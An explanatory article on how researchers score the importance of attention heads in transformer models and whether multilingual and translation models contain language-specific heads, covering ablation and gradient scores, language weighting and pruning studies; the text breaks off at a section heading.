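# Language- and domain-specific attention heads in multilingual and code-trained models

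## Attention heads and how their importance is measured

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between positions in a text. The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models. GPT-2 small, an English language model from 2019, has 144 heads, and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that supports 23 languages, has 1,024. Researchers found early on that they could switch off many of the heads in a trained model with little effect on its performance. The best-known experiments measured performance on English text, or on translation between English and one other language. A head that contributes nothing to English may still matter for Swahili, Korean or Python, and later experiments have looked for language-specific heads, which matter much more for one or a few of the tested languages than for the others. All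 of this work requires a numerical measure of how much a head matters.

### What a head computes

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced which heads produce that answer.

The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. At the last token, "to", a head multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a *query*. It multiplies the vector of every token so far by two other matrices, which gives each token a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the query with a token's key is that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head adds up the values using these weights. Finally the *output projection*, one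 more matrix, converts the sum back into the format of the token vectors, so that the model can add it to the vector at "to". With $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $n$ for the last position:

$$\mathrm{head}_h(x) = W_O^h \sum_{i \le n} \alpha_i \, W_V^h x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_n)^\top (W_K^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (In some models a head also uses the tokens that come later, and then the sum runs over the whole sentence.)

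Three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small have most of the visible effect in this example. They put a large weight on "Mary", and what they add to the vector at "to" raises the model's score for that name. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a toolkit for interpretability experiments, includes a rerun of this case. In the rerun, the three heads put an average of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46 of their weight on the correct name.

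### The ablation score

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so it is easy to put a multiplier on each one. With a gate $g_h$ on head $h$, the attention output of the layer becomes

$$\sum_h g_h \, \mathrm{head}_h(x)$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head as it is, and a gate of 0 removes it. Ablation means setting a gate to 0 in a trained model to see what changes. Pruning means removing the head permanently.

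The usual measure of a language model's performance is the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In sentences like the one above, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of 49 percent on average, and a probability of exactly 0.49 corresponds to a loss of 0.71 on that token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Adding 0.01 to the average loss raises perplexity by about 1 percent, whatever its starting value.

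For translation, the older papers mostly report BLEU. This score, from 0 to 100, measures how many of the words and sequences of up to four words in a machine translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. A difference of a few tenths of a point is small.

The ablation score of a head is the average rise in loss when its gate goes from 1 to 0:

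$$A_h = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\mathcal{L}(x;\, g_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x)\big]$$

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *Focusing on Language*, where they search for language-specific heads. A positive score means the head helps, a score near zero means the model does equally well without it, and a negative score means the model does better without it. Each score applies only to the evaluation text $X$, and the formula does not specify what $X$ should be.

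Setting a head's output to zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, in which case zeroing it does damage that has little to do with the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for this reason, and instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences.

### The gradient score

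Scoring every head by ablation takes one run through the evaluation text per head. For Aya-23-8B that means 1,024 runs, and another 1,024 for each further language. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, got around this with calculus. The slope of the loss at $g_h = 1$ gives a straight-line estimate of what the loss would be at $g_h = 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\, g_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h}$$

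Backpropagation, the procedure that computes such slopes during training, delivers the slopes for all the gates in one backward pass. The gradient score is their average size:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h}\right|$$

Michel and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging because large positive and negative slopes on different examples would otherwise cancel. They also rescale the scores within each layer before ranking all heads together.

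Taking the absolute value hides whether a head helps or harms the model. If closing one gate raises the loss by 0.2 on every sentence and closing another lowers it by 0.2, both heads get the same gradient score, provided the straight-line estimate is right, even though the second head is harmful. Held and Yang (2022) raised this objection in *Shapley Head Pruning* because they wanted to find harmful heads. They used Shapley values instead, which average a head's effect over many combinations of the other heads. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to keep the sign. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) explains that a negative slope means amplifying the head would lower the loss, so the head helps, and a positive slope means the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore count only the negative slopes.

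The estimate's accuracy also depends on how close to linear the network's response is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied a score closely related to the gradient score, which estimates the effect of swapping a component's output for another one. They traced most of the error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to the change. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a comparison between such estimates and real swaps for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two lists of the 20 most influential heads overlapped by 95 percent, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. This supports using the estimates to shortlist important heads, but gives less support for using them in pruning, which starts from the bottom of the ranking.

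### Heads that cover for each other

The ablation score and the gradient score both describe a change to one head while all the others stay active, which can hide a head's importance. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the gap between the model's scores for the correct and the wrong name shrank by only about 5 percent, because other heads that normally do not copy the name took over. In the *MURANO* rerun, the gap grew slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so judging the three heads by this ablation alone would make them look useless.

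Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on general text rather than one sentence pattern. They found that later parts of the network often made up for part of the loss, though how much varied greatly from token to token. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation in which some later components oppose the signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. In their tests on true-or-false questions in four models, 68 of 81 later components responded in proportion to the strength of the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. For most of these components, then, no special backup mechanism has to switch on.

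A low ablation score is ambiguous. The head may be inactive on the evaluation text, or it may be active but have its function taken over by other components when it is removed. If two heads can compensate for each other, each looks unimportant unless both are ablated together. Testing for this directly takes a lot of compute, since a model with 1,024 heads has more than half a million pairs, and even more combinations in larger groups.

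### The two results of 2019

The belief that most heads are dispensable goes back to two papers from 2019, which tested it in quite different ways.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied heads in the encoder, the part of a translation model that processes the source sentence. They took a trained English–Russian model, put a gate on each encoder head, and continued training with an added penalty for open gates. Gradient descent cannot work with a plain count of open gates, so they made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised its probability of being nonzero. Almost every gate ended up clearly open or clearly closed. On data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such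 as attending to the neighbouring word, linking a verb to its subject, or picking out the rarest word in the sentence.

A second English–Russian model, trained on film and television subtitles, needed only 4 encoder heads to stay within 0.25 BLEU of its full score. So the number of heads needed differed between two kinds of text even within one language pair.

Later summaries tend to omit that the rest of the encoder kept learning while the gates closed, and that some functions moved from one head to another. Voita and colleagues showed that an encoder can learn to manage with ten heads, but this doesn't mean that the other 38 did nothing in the original model. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the same distinction between a head's importance when the other heads can adapt and its importance when they stay fixed.

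Michel and colleagues ablated the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English–French model one at a time, keeping everything else fixed. Only 8 ablations changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. With 96 tests at a 1 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the lowest gradient scores, and could remove about 20 percent without a noticeable drop in BLEU. In BERT, an English model with 144 heads, they could remove about 40 percent without a noticeable drop on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points performance fell sharply. Although the gradient score is an approximation, it gave a better pruning order than the measured single-head differences, perhaps because most of those differences were within the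 noise.

Removing heads did more harm in some parts of the model than in others. Keeping only the single best head for attention to the source sentence in the decoder's last layer lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) overstate the result from Michel and colleagues. They credit the 2019 paper with showing that 70–90 percent of BERT's heads are removable, but its highest figure is 60 percent, for classifying the sentiment of English film reviews.

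### Dispensable on which text?

Michel and colleagues knew that their findings held only for specific, rather small test sets, so they repeated the single-head ablations on noisier English–French text for the translation model and on other genres of English for BERT. The effects of removing a head correlated at above 0.5 between the old and new sets, and the most influential heads tended to be the same, which they took as a sign that these heads are "universally" important. But they tested each model only in its original language or language pair. Testing other languages would not have been useful, because a version of BERT trained on English has no heads specific to a language such as Swahili.

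Work on newer models has also mostly used English. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, computed ablation scores for Llama-3-8B on English reasoning problems and found that most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored near zero. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the deeper layers of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, heads that put most of their weight on the marker at the start of every text tend to be the ones whose removal lowers scores least on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English.

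Even within English, the choice of text can change how important a head appears. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used English Wikipedia articles to learn gates for GPT-2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They removed 729 of its 1,200 heads, and perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random raised it to 147, so the gates did identify which heads matter for Wikipedia text. Yet the pruned model could reproduce only 473 of the 5,540 web passages that the full model had memorised. Gates learned from story passages instead removed 558 heads, and the selection differed.

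A head's importance could vary much more between languages than between an encyclopedia and a story. For example, ablating a head in a multilingual model might add 0.5 to the loss on Swahili and nothing on English. Its ablation score would then be zero on English text, and averaging over many languages would still make it look minor. A pruning method that relied on the English score would remove this head among the first, and an English test afterwards would show no damage. The 2019 results showed that many heads are dispensable on the texts used for evaluation, but not whether real models contain heads like this one, or how many.

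## How the language mix of the test text changes the ranking

When a test text contains several languages, each head gets a single score, averaged over every token. Each language counts in proportion to its number of tokens. If most of the text is English, the scores mostly measure what the heads do for English, which can distort the ranking.

### A weighted average

Suppose the evaluation text has $N$ tokens, $N_c$ of them in language $c$, and let $I(h,c)$ be the ablation score of head $h$ on the tokens of language $c$ alone. Adding up the changes in loss language by language and dividing by $N$ gives the score on the whole text:

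$$I(h) = \sum_c w(c)\, I(h,c), \qquad w(c) = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

The weights sum to 1 and depend only on the text and the tokenizer. The gradient score follows the same formula before any rescaling within layers, but Michel and colleagues average over examples, so $w(c)$ is then a language's share of the examples. The language mix can also skew calibration text, the small sample that a pruning method runs through a model to decide which of the model's weights to remove.

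Here is an invented example. A test text consists of 95 percent English tokens and 5 percent Swahili tokens. Removing head A adds 0.010 to the loss in both languages. Removing head B adds nothing in English and 0.150 in Swahili. Their scores are

$$I(A) = 0.95 \times 0.010 + 0.05 \times 0.010 = 0.010$$
$$I(B) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.150 = 0.0075$$

Head B ranks below head A, so a pruning method would remove it first. But removing head B multiplies perplexity on Swahili by $e^{0.150} \approx 1.16$, while removing head A multiplies it by only 1.01. Perplexity on the mixed text rises by about 1 percent in either case, so testing on the same mix afterwards would not reveal the greater loss on Swahili.

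The order in which the method removes the two heads depends on how much Swahili the test text contains. Head B scores $0.150\,w$, where $w$ is the Swahili share, so it overtakes head A's score of 0.010 once $w$ exceeds 0.010/0.150, or about 6.7 percent. The method therefore removes head B first when the text is 5 percent Swahili, but head A first when it is 7 percent.

A third invented head, C, lowers the loss in English by 0.004 when removed and raises it in Swahili by 0.050. This is a small case of interference, meaning that the model does worse in one language because it also serves another. On the mixed text head C scores

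$$I(C) = 0.95 \times (-0.004) + 0.05 \times 0.050 = -0.0013$$

Deleting head C would raise Swahili perplexity by about 5 percent, even though its negative score suggests that deletion would improve the model. The gradient score uses an absolute value, which prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling in this way, but head C would still rank last. If the slopes were exact and had the same sign on every example in a language, it would score 0.0063, the lowest of the three heads.

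Head B is not far-fetched: researchers have found a head in XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, that helps only Swahili.

The weighted average is the right score for some purposes. If 95 percent of the tokens that a deployed model handles are English, removing head B before head A does less damage per token. But the ranking is misleading when people assume it applies to every language in the mix, or when the proportions only reflect which text was easy to collect.

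### Token counts, baseline losses and small samples

The weights in the formula are shares of tokens, which can differ a lot from shares of words or sentences. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually has single tokens for strings that were common in the text used to build it. It cuts text in rarer languages into more pieces. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran 11 tokenizers on the same sentences in English and 19 African languages, and found that Swahili takes 1.29 to 2.02 times as many tokens per word as English, depending on the tokenizer. If 5 percent of the words in a test text are Swahili, then 6.4 to 9.6 percent of its tokens are Swahili. The 6.7 percent threshold in the invented example falls inside that range.

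Counting per word overstates the difference somewhat, because one Swahili word can express what takes several words in English. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, avoided this by comparing whole translated sentences. Llama 3's tokenizer produces 5.85 times as many tokens for a Bengali sentence as for its English counterpart, and GPT-4o's produces 1.72 times as many. A test set with equal numbers of English and Bengali sentences would therefore be roughly 85 percent Bengali by tokens for Llama 3 and 63 percent for GPT-4o.

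A low ratio can also be a bad sign. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer uses only 0.71 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, probably because it lacks the Amharic script and replaces whole words with a single "unknown" marker.

The number of tokens also affects the loss per token. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small language models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using text with the same content throughout. The rank correlation between the number of tokens in the test text and the loss per token was −0.93, so text split into more tokens looked easier to predict. One reason is that the loss on a sentence is spread over more tokens. With the total loss on each sentence instead, the correlation was only −0.19 and not statistically significant.

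Ablation scores have the same problem. Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens and its Swahili translation has 32. Removing head A increases the loss by 0.010 per token in both languages, but it increases the total loss by 0.20 on the English sentence and 0.32 on the Swahili one. Measuring the change in total loss on translated sentences, with the same number of sentences per language, largely removes the tokenizer's effect on both the weights and the scores. However, this test requires translations, which may not resemble what people write in Swahili.

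The second difficulty is that a model usually starts from a higher loss in a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data. Say the loss per token is 2.0 in English and 4.0 in Swahili (again invented), and removing a head adds 0.010 to both. That is 0.5 percent of the starting loss in English and 0.25 percent in Swahili, so the head looks twice as important for English. But perplexity rises by 0.07 in English and 0.55 in Swahili, so by that measure the head looks about seven times as important for Swahili. The plain difference in loss seems the most defensible choice, since equal differences correspond to equal percentage rises in perplexity, here about 1 percent in both languages.

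Gradient scores depend more on the starting loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This slope is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the correct token, so a language the model predicts badly will tend to have steeper slopes for all heads, whatever each head does.

Measuring the effect of ablations by accuracy will make every head look dispensable in a language where the model is already guessing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small got none of 200 simple additions right. No ablation could lower that accuracy, although it could still lower the probability of the correct answers.

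Sampling noise also affects the ranking. In the 95-to-5 mix, a sample of 200 sentences contains about 10 in Swahili. If the effect of removing a head has a standard deviation of 0.3 across sentences, an average over 10 sentences has a standard error of about 0.095, so even head B's 0.150 would be hard to tell from zero.

Scores can be quite stable on uniform text. Huang tested every head of GPT-2 small on short word sequences that the model had to continue by copying. The rankings from two separate sets of 100 sequences correlated at 0.974. But every sequence followed the same pattern, and ordinary sentences vary much more.

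Showing that a head matters *more* for one kind of text than for another is harder than showing that it matters at all. Huang took the five heads with the largest effect on copying in the first set. In the second set, removing one of them hurt copying by 0.412 on average, more than for any of 1,000 random groups of five heads. The effect was also larger on copying than on the additions, but about 8 percent of random groups showed at least as large a gap, and in a repeat with 500 examples about 27 percent did. The gap did hold up in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. A claim that a head is language-specific is also about a gap between two effects, so it needs more data. The number of comparisons is another problem, because scoring every head of Aya-23-8B in all 23 of its languages gives 23,552 scores, and a test at the 1 percent level would flag about 235 of them by chance alone.

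### Other ways to combine the languages

The table applies several rules to the three invented heads. In the row for average rank, a rank of 1 means most important.

| Rule | Head A | Head B | Head C | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.010 | 0 | −0.004 | C, B, A |
| 95% English, 5% Swahili | 0.010 | 0.0075 | −0.0013 | C, B, A |
| Equal weights | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.023 | A, C, B |
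| Average rank within each language | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | C, A, B |
| Maximum over languages | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.050 | A, C, B |

All of these start from a separate score for each language, and reporting those scores is the best protection against a misleading average. It takes more compute and requires enough text in every language. Some uses don't need a combined ranking. Held and Yang scored heads language by language and pruned a different set for each one, so each language's version of the model differs from the original only in 144 on-or-off settings. But someone who wants one smaller model for all languages has to combine the scores.

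The simplest fix is to weight all languages equally. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) does the same with datasets when it averages a head's importance over several of them. With two languages, equal weighting clearly ranks head B first. With 20 languages, however, each has a weight of 5 percent, so a head that adds 0.150 in only one of them again scores 0.0075. Head B falls below head A once there are more than 15 languages. Equal weighting also favours the language family with the most members in the test.

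An average that weights every translation direction equally can hide large differences between them. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) pruned individual weights rather than whole heads. They removed the smallest 30 percent of the weights in M2M-100, a translation model for 100 languages, without retraining it. The model's average score on a version of BLEU across 3,763 translation directions fell from 22.44 to 20.95, or 6.6 percent, but some directions improved significantly and others collapsed. The relative losses were larger for languages with less training data.

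Ranking the heads within each language and then averaging the ranks removes differences of scale, so a higher starting loss or more tokens per sentence in Swahili would not affect the result. The method also discards effect sizes. A language in which no head matters much still has a top-ranked head, and noise largely decides the order of the many heads that score near zero. In the table, head C comes last even though removing it raises perplexity on Swahili by 5 percent.

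Taking the maximum score across languages keeps any head that matters a lot in at least one of them. This seems the most natural rule for a model that has to stay usable in all its languages, since it scores each head by the language that would lose the most without it. However, noise inflates the maximum. If a head has no effect in any of 23 languages, and the errors are independent and of equal size, the largest of its 23 measured scores will still average about 1.9 standard errors above zero. When the errors differ in size, the maximum tends to come from the language with the smallest sample. The rule also leaves fewer heads to prune, and it doesn't count any harm a head does in other languages.

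*HydraHead* (2026) applies a related rule to five tests of finding a fact in a long text, counting a head as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 0.01 on at least one test. The paper warns that the ranks of individual heads are noisy even where the selected set is robust, so it relies on the set. Requiring an effect to recur on fresh text, as in Huang's experiment, would be a further safeguard.

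### Pruning multilingual BERT

*On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2021) directly compares English tests with tests in other languages on a real model, although it examines groups of heads rather than single ones. The model is a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The researchers removed either a random share of the heads or all the heads in chosen layers, then trained the model on a task for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it. They averaged the results for random pruning over three runs.

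The English tests were four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The multilingual test was XNLI, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built by extending MultiNLI to 15 languages. For each pair of sentences, the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You can leave" follows from "You don't have to stay there." The team collected 7,500 new pairs in English, had professionals translate them into the other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and reused the English labels. *Revisiting Language Encoding in Learning Multilingual Representations* (2021) reports 2,490 validation pairs and 5,010 test pairs per language. Since every language has the same pairs, averaging the accuracies weights the languages equally, however the tokenizer splits the text.

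Copying the labels could introduce errors, so Conneau and colleagues had bilingual annotators label 100 pairs in English and another 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original label 85 percent of the time in English and 83 percent in French. These results are reassuring for French but provide little evidence about the labels in Swahili.

XNLI is designed for cross-lingual transfer, in which a model trained on a task in one language is used for that task in another. Budhraja and colleagues trained on English pairs from MultiNLI and tested in English and ten other languages.

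Removing half the heads at random lowered accuracy by about 2 percent of its original value on the English GLUE tasks and by about 5 percent across languages on XNLI. Removing 90 percent lowered it by about 7.5 percent on GLUE and 10 to 15 percent on XNLI. Pruning up to a quarter of the heads lowered XNLI accuracy by only about 2.5 percent. On the GLUE tasks, pruning hurt multilingual BERT no more than the English-only version. The researchers had expected the multilingual model to have fewer heads to spare because it shares them among 104 languages. Testing only in English would have made pruning the multilingual model seem no riskier than pruning the English one.

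These percentages may understate the harm to the weakest languages, because guessing gets a third of XNLI right. A relative fall of 10 percent from an accuracy of 80 percent removes 17 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, while the same fall from 50 percent removes 30 percent.

The results by layer come closest to a change of ranking. On the English tasks, the middle layers mattered most, and the top and bottom layers mattered about equally. On MultiNLI, the English counterpart of XNLI, accuracy was 78.5 percent after removing all heads in the top six layers, 78.7 percent for the bottom six and 76.7 percent for the middle six. On XNLI, the bottom layers mattered more than the top ones, and for most languages the middle layers no longer stood out. Whether to prune the top or the bottom half of the model would therefore make hardly any difference on English MultiNLI, but it would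 matter for Turkish or Swahili.

The gap between bottom and top layers was largest for the agglutinative languages in the test, Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many short parts. It was smallest for the languages that the researchers grouped with English as having subject–verb–object order. When the researchers compared languages by amount of training text, the gap was largest for low-resource languages and smallest for high-resource ones. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that the bottom layers hold most of the information shared across languages, while the top layers specialise in the task as learned in English.

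The training after pruning makes this harder to interpret, because the remaining heads could compensate for the missing ones, as in Voita and colleagues' translation model. One epoch was enough to reach 93 percent of the final accuracy. For XNLI, the training used only English, so it could repair damage to English directly, but damage to Swahili only as far as the two languages rely on the same parts of the model. Some of the difference between 2 and 5 percent may come from this training rather than from the pruning.

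Work on pruning individual weights also suggests that training matters. Without retraining, M2M-100 got worse in many low-resource translation directions when 30 percent of its weights were removed. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) combined pruning with fine-tuning, and 26 of 40 languages did slightly better with 50 to 70 percent of the weights removed. The language groups that started out weakest lost the most only at extreme pruning levels. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

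Budhraja and colleagues removed heads at random or by layer, so they have no score for any individual head. Their results would look much the same whether the bottom layers contained a few heads vital to Swahili or many heads that each helped it a little, so the results do not show that language-specific heads exist.

The explanation by language type is also uncertain because several factors vary together. The three high-resource languages, English, Spanish and German, are all in the subject–verb–object group, as the researchers note. Arabic is the only verb–subject–object language in the test, and only two of the languages are agglutinative. Swahili has the same basic word order as English, so its place in the results may have more to do with its word structure, its small share of the training text, or other differences from English.

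Pruning may also lower a model's Swahili score by disrupting cross-lingual transfer. The pruned model may still process Swahili adequately but no longer be able to apply to it what it learned from English examples. Another common way of using XNLI, in which researchers translate the training data and then train and test in the same language, could help to distinguish this from poor processing of Swahili itself. If the same pruning still lowered the Swahili score more than the English score after training on Swahili, failed transfer from English could not be the whole explanation.

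## A translation model from five languages into English

Budhraja and colleagues pruned multilingual BERT without scoring individual heads. In the same year, Kim, Besacier and colleagues ranked the heads of a translation model separately for five source languages in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021). The rankings were mostly alike. But the model translates only into English, and later work suggests that this matters a great deal.

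### The model and the test sentences

The model comes from *A Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Model for Biomedical Data* (Bérard, Kim and colleagues, 2020) and translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. Its encoder has six layers of 16 heads, 96 in all. Its decoder, which writes the translation, has three layers with 16 encoder-decoder heads each, 48 in all. These heads bring the source text into the translation by taking their queries from the English written so far and their keys and values from the encoder's vectors for the source sentence. The decoder's other 48 heads attend only to the English already written, and Kim and colleagues did not rank them.

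The training data ranged from 128.8 million sentence pairs for French to 13.8 million for Korean. In 8 million of the Korean pairs, the Korean text was machine-translated from English. On test sets of talks, the model scores 48.8 BLEU from Spanish, 31.6 from German and 21.3 from Korean.

Kim and colleagues had first looked at a smaller model with 20 source languages, where the heads' attention patterns were very similar across languages. They suspected that this model might lack the capacity for language-specific heads, so they switched to a larger model with fewer languages.

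For the main experiment, they used transcripts of TED talks and kept only the sentences available in all five languages, 1,771 for ranking the heads and 2,137 for testing. The English reference translations were the same for every language. Differences between the rankings therefore can't come from different topics or an uneven language mix. Since the target is always English, a head specific to a language pair is specific to the source language.

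### Three scores read from attention weights

Kim and colleagues first tried three scores that take little compute because they require only each head's attention weights and no ablation. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that a head puts on token $j$ when it computes its output for token $i$. In an encoder head, both tokens belong to the source sentence. In an encoder-decoder head, $i$ is a position in the English translation and $j$ is a source token.

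*Confidence*, which Voita and colleagues had introduced, is the largest weight at each of the $|I|$ positions, averaged over the sentence:

$$\mathrm{conf} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i} \max_{j} \alpha_{ij}$$

*Variance* measures how widely the weights spread around their average position $\mu_i$. The minus sign gives tightly focused heads the higher scores:

$$\mathrm{var} = -\sum_{i} \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} (\mu_i - j)^2, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_j j\, \alpha_{ij}$$

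*Coverage* adds up the attention that each token receives, squares the totals and sums them:

$$\mathrm{cov} = \sum_{j} \Big( \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij} \Big)^2$$

Three invented encoder heads, applied to a sentence of four tokens, show how the scores differ:

| What the head does | Confidence | Variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends to one token, a different one each time | 1 | 0 | 4 |
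| All four tokens attend only to the full stop | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Each token spreads its attention evenly | 0.25 | −5 | 4 |

Confidence and variance do not distinguish the first head from the second. This is a problem if heads like the second do little, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found for heads that attend mostly to the start marker in newer models. Coverage, by Kim and colleagues' formula, is highest for the head that attends only to the full stop, although they describe it as measuring whether a head has attended to the whole input.

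A more basic limitation is that attention weights are only part of what a head computes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the output also depends on the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Even a large output has no effect if later layers don't use it.

A head can also attend to the same thing in two languages but matter in only one of them. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) studied how a version of the multilingual model NLLB-200 chooses German and French pronouns when translating from English. The right pronoun depends on the noun it refers to, so they forced single heads to put 1 percent or 99 percent of their weight on that noun and measured how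 often the model still preferred the correct pronoun. One decoder head attended to the noun in both languages, but forcing its weight down to 1 percent lowered accuracy in German and made no difference in French. The comparison is imperfect because the model was already right 92 percent of the time in French, against 78 percent in German, and most effects were smaller in French. Still, a score based on attention weights would have been about equal for this head in both languages.

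### Sequential backward selection

The second method measures importance directly, by removing heads and checking the translations. For the encoder of one language pair, it works like this:

1. Switch off one head, translate the 1,771 sentences, compute BLEU and switch the head back on. Do this for each of the 96 heads.
2. Remove the head whose absence did the least damage. It ranks as the least important.
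3. Test each of the remaining 95 heads in the same way, with the first one still off, and again remove the least damaging.
4. Continue until no heads are left. The last to go ranks as the most important.

For each language, this takes 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 4,656 translation runs, and the 48 encoder-decoder heads take another 1,176. Kim and colleagues put the first figure at almost 96², or 9,216, but the procedure they describe needs only about half that. The total for five languages is 29,160 runs, or about 52 million translated sentences. A model with 1,024 heads would need 524,800 runs per language, which is probably why the method has not become common for large language models.

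The extra computation helps when two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other. The procedure removes one early, and the other's measured importance then matches its actual importance.

When either of two heads can do the same job, the order in which the procedure removes them may be nearly random. Suppose that French and Korean both use heads P and Q, that either head is enough on its own, and that losing both costs 2 BLEU. If tiny differences in BLEU lead the procedure to remove P first for French and Q first for Korean, P will rank low for French and high for Korean, and Q will rank the opposite way. Both heads will look language-specific, although the two languages use them identically. Ranking the heads twice for the same language, on different sentences, would show how often this happens, but Kim and colleagues do not report doing so.

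### Mostly the same heads

On all three attention scores, the important heads were the same for every language pair. Without retraining, removing about 30 percent of the encoder heads (roughly 29) or of the encoder-decoder heads (roughly 14) lowered BLEU very little. Of the three scores, which take little compute, confidence was best for choosing which encoder heads to prune, and coverage was best for encoder-decoder heads. Sequential backward selection did better than all three, and random removal did worse.

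Kim and colleagues then tested whether pruning by a language's own ranking gives higher BLEU scores than pruning by a common ranking computed on all five languages. They pruned the model both ways for each language and compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. None of the 40 comparisons (four ranking methods, five languages, two types of head) was significant. The lowest p-value was 0.137, for French encoder heads ranked by sequential backward selection.

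This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test ignores how many heads had been removed when each score was measured. Suppose BLEU falls steadily from 40 to 0 as all 96 heads are removed, and the language's own ranking scores 1 point higher at every step. A Mann–Whitney test on the two sets of 96 scores would give a p-value of about 0.55, because 1 point is small next to the 40-point range within each set. The gap would have to exceed 3 points at every step to be significant at the 5 percent level. A test that compared the two rankings at the same number of removed heads would be much more sensitive. The result rules out a large benefit from language-specific rankings but does little to rule out a small one.

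### Two exceptions

A few heads did rank very differently across languages. The clearest case is an encoder-decoder head that ranked least important for Korean but quite important for the other four languages. Masking it alone raised BLEU for translation from Korean by 0.03 and lowered BLEU for the other languages by up to 0.5. Kim and colleagues also mention an encoder head that ranked very high for Korean and low for Spanish, but give no BLEU figures for it.

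A difference of half a BLEU point is small. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared BLEU differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.52 points, people preferred the higher-scoring one only about 55 percent of the time. BLEU matched human preferences more often for closely related systems, and a model with one masked head is very closely related to the original, so a 0.5-point difference may be more meaningful here. However, this head stood out among 48 because its ranks differed so much, and selecting extreme cases exaggerates the differences. The Korean score also starts at about half the average of the other languages, so it has less room to fall.

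If the difference is real, its cause is unclear. Korean, the only source language from outside Europe, differs from the other four in script and word order, but it also has the least training data, much of it synthetic. With only one such language, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Adding Japanese and Turkish, which also put the verb at the end, would have helped.

### What changes when the target is not English

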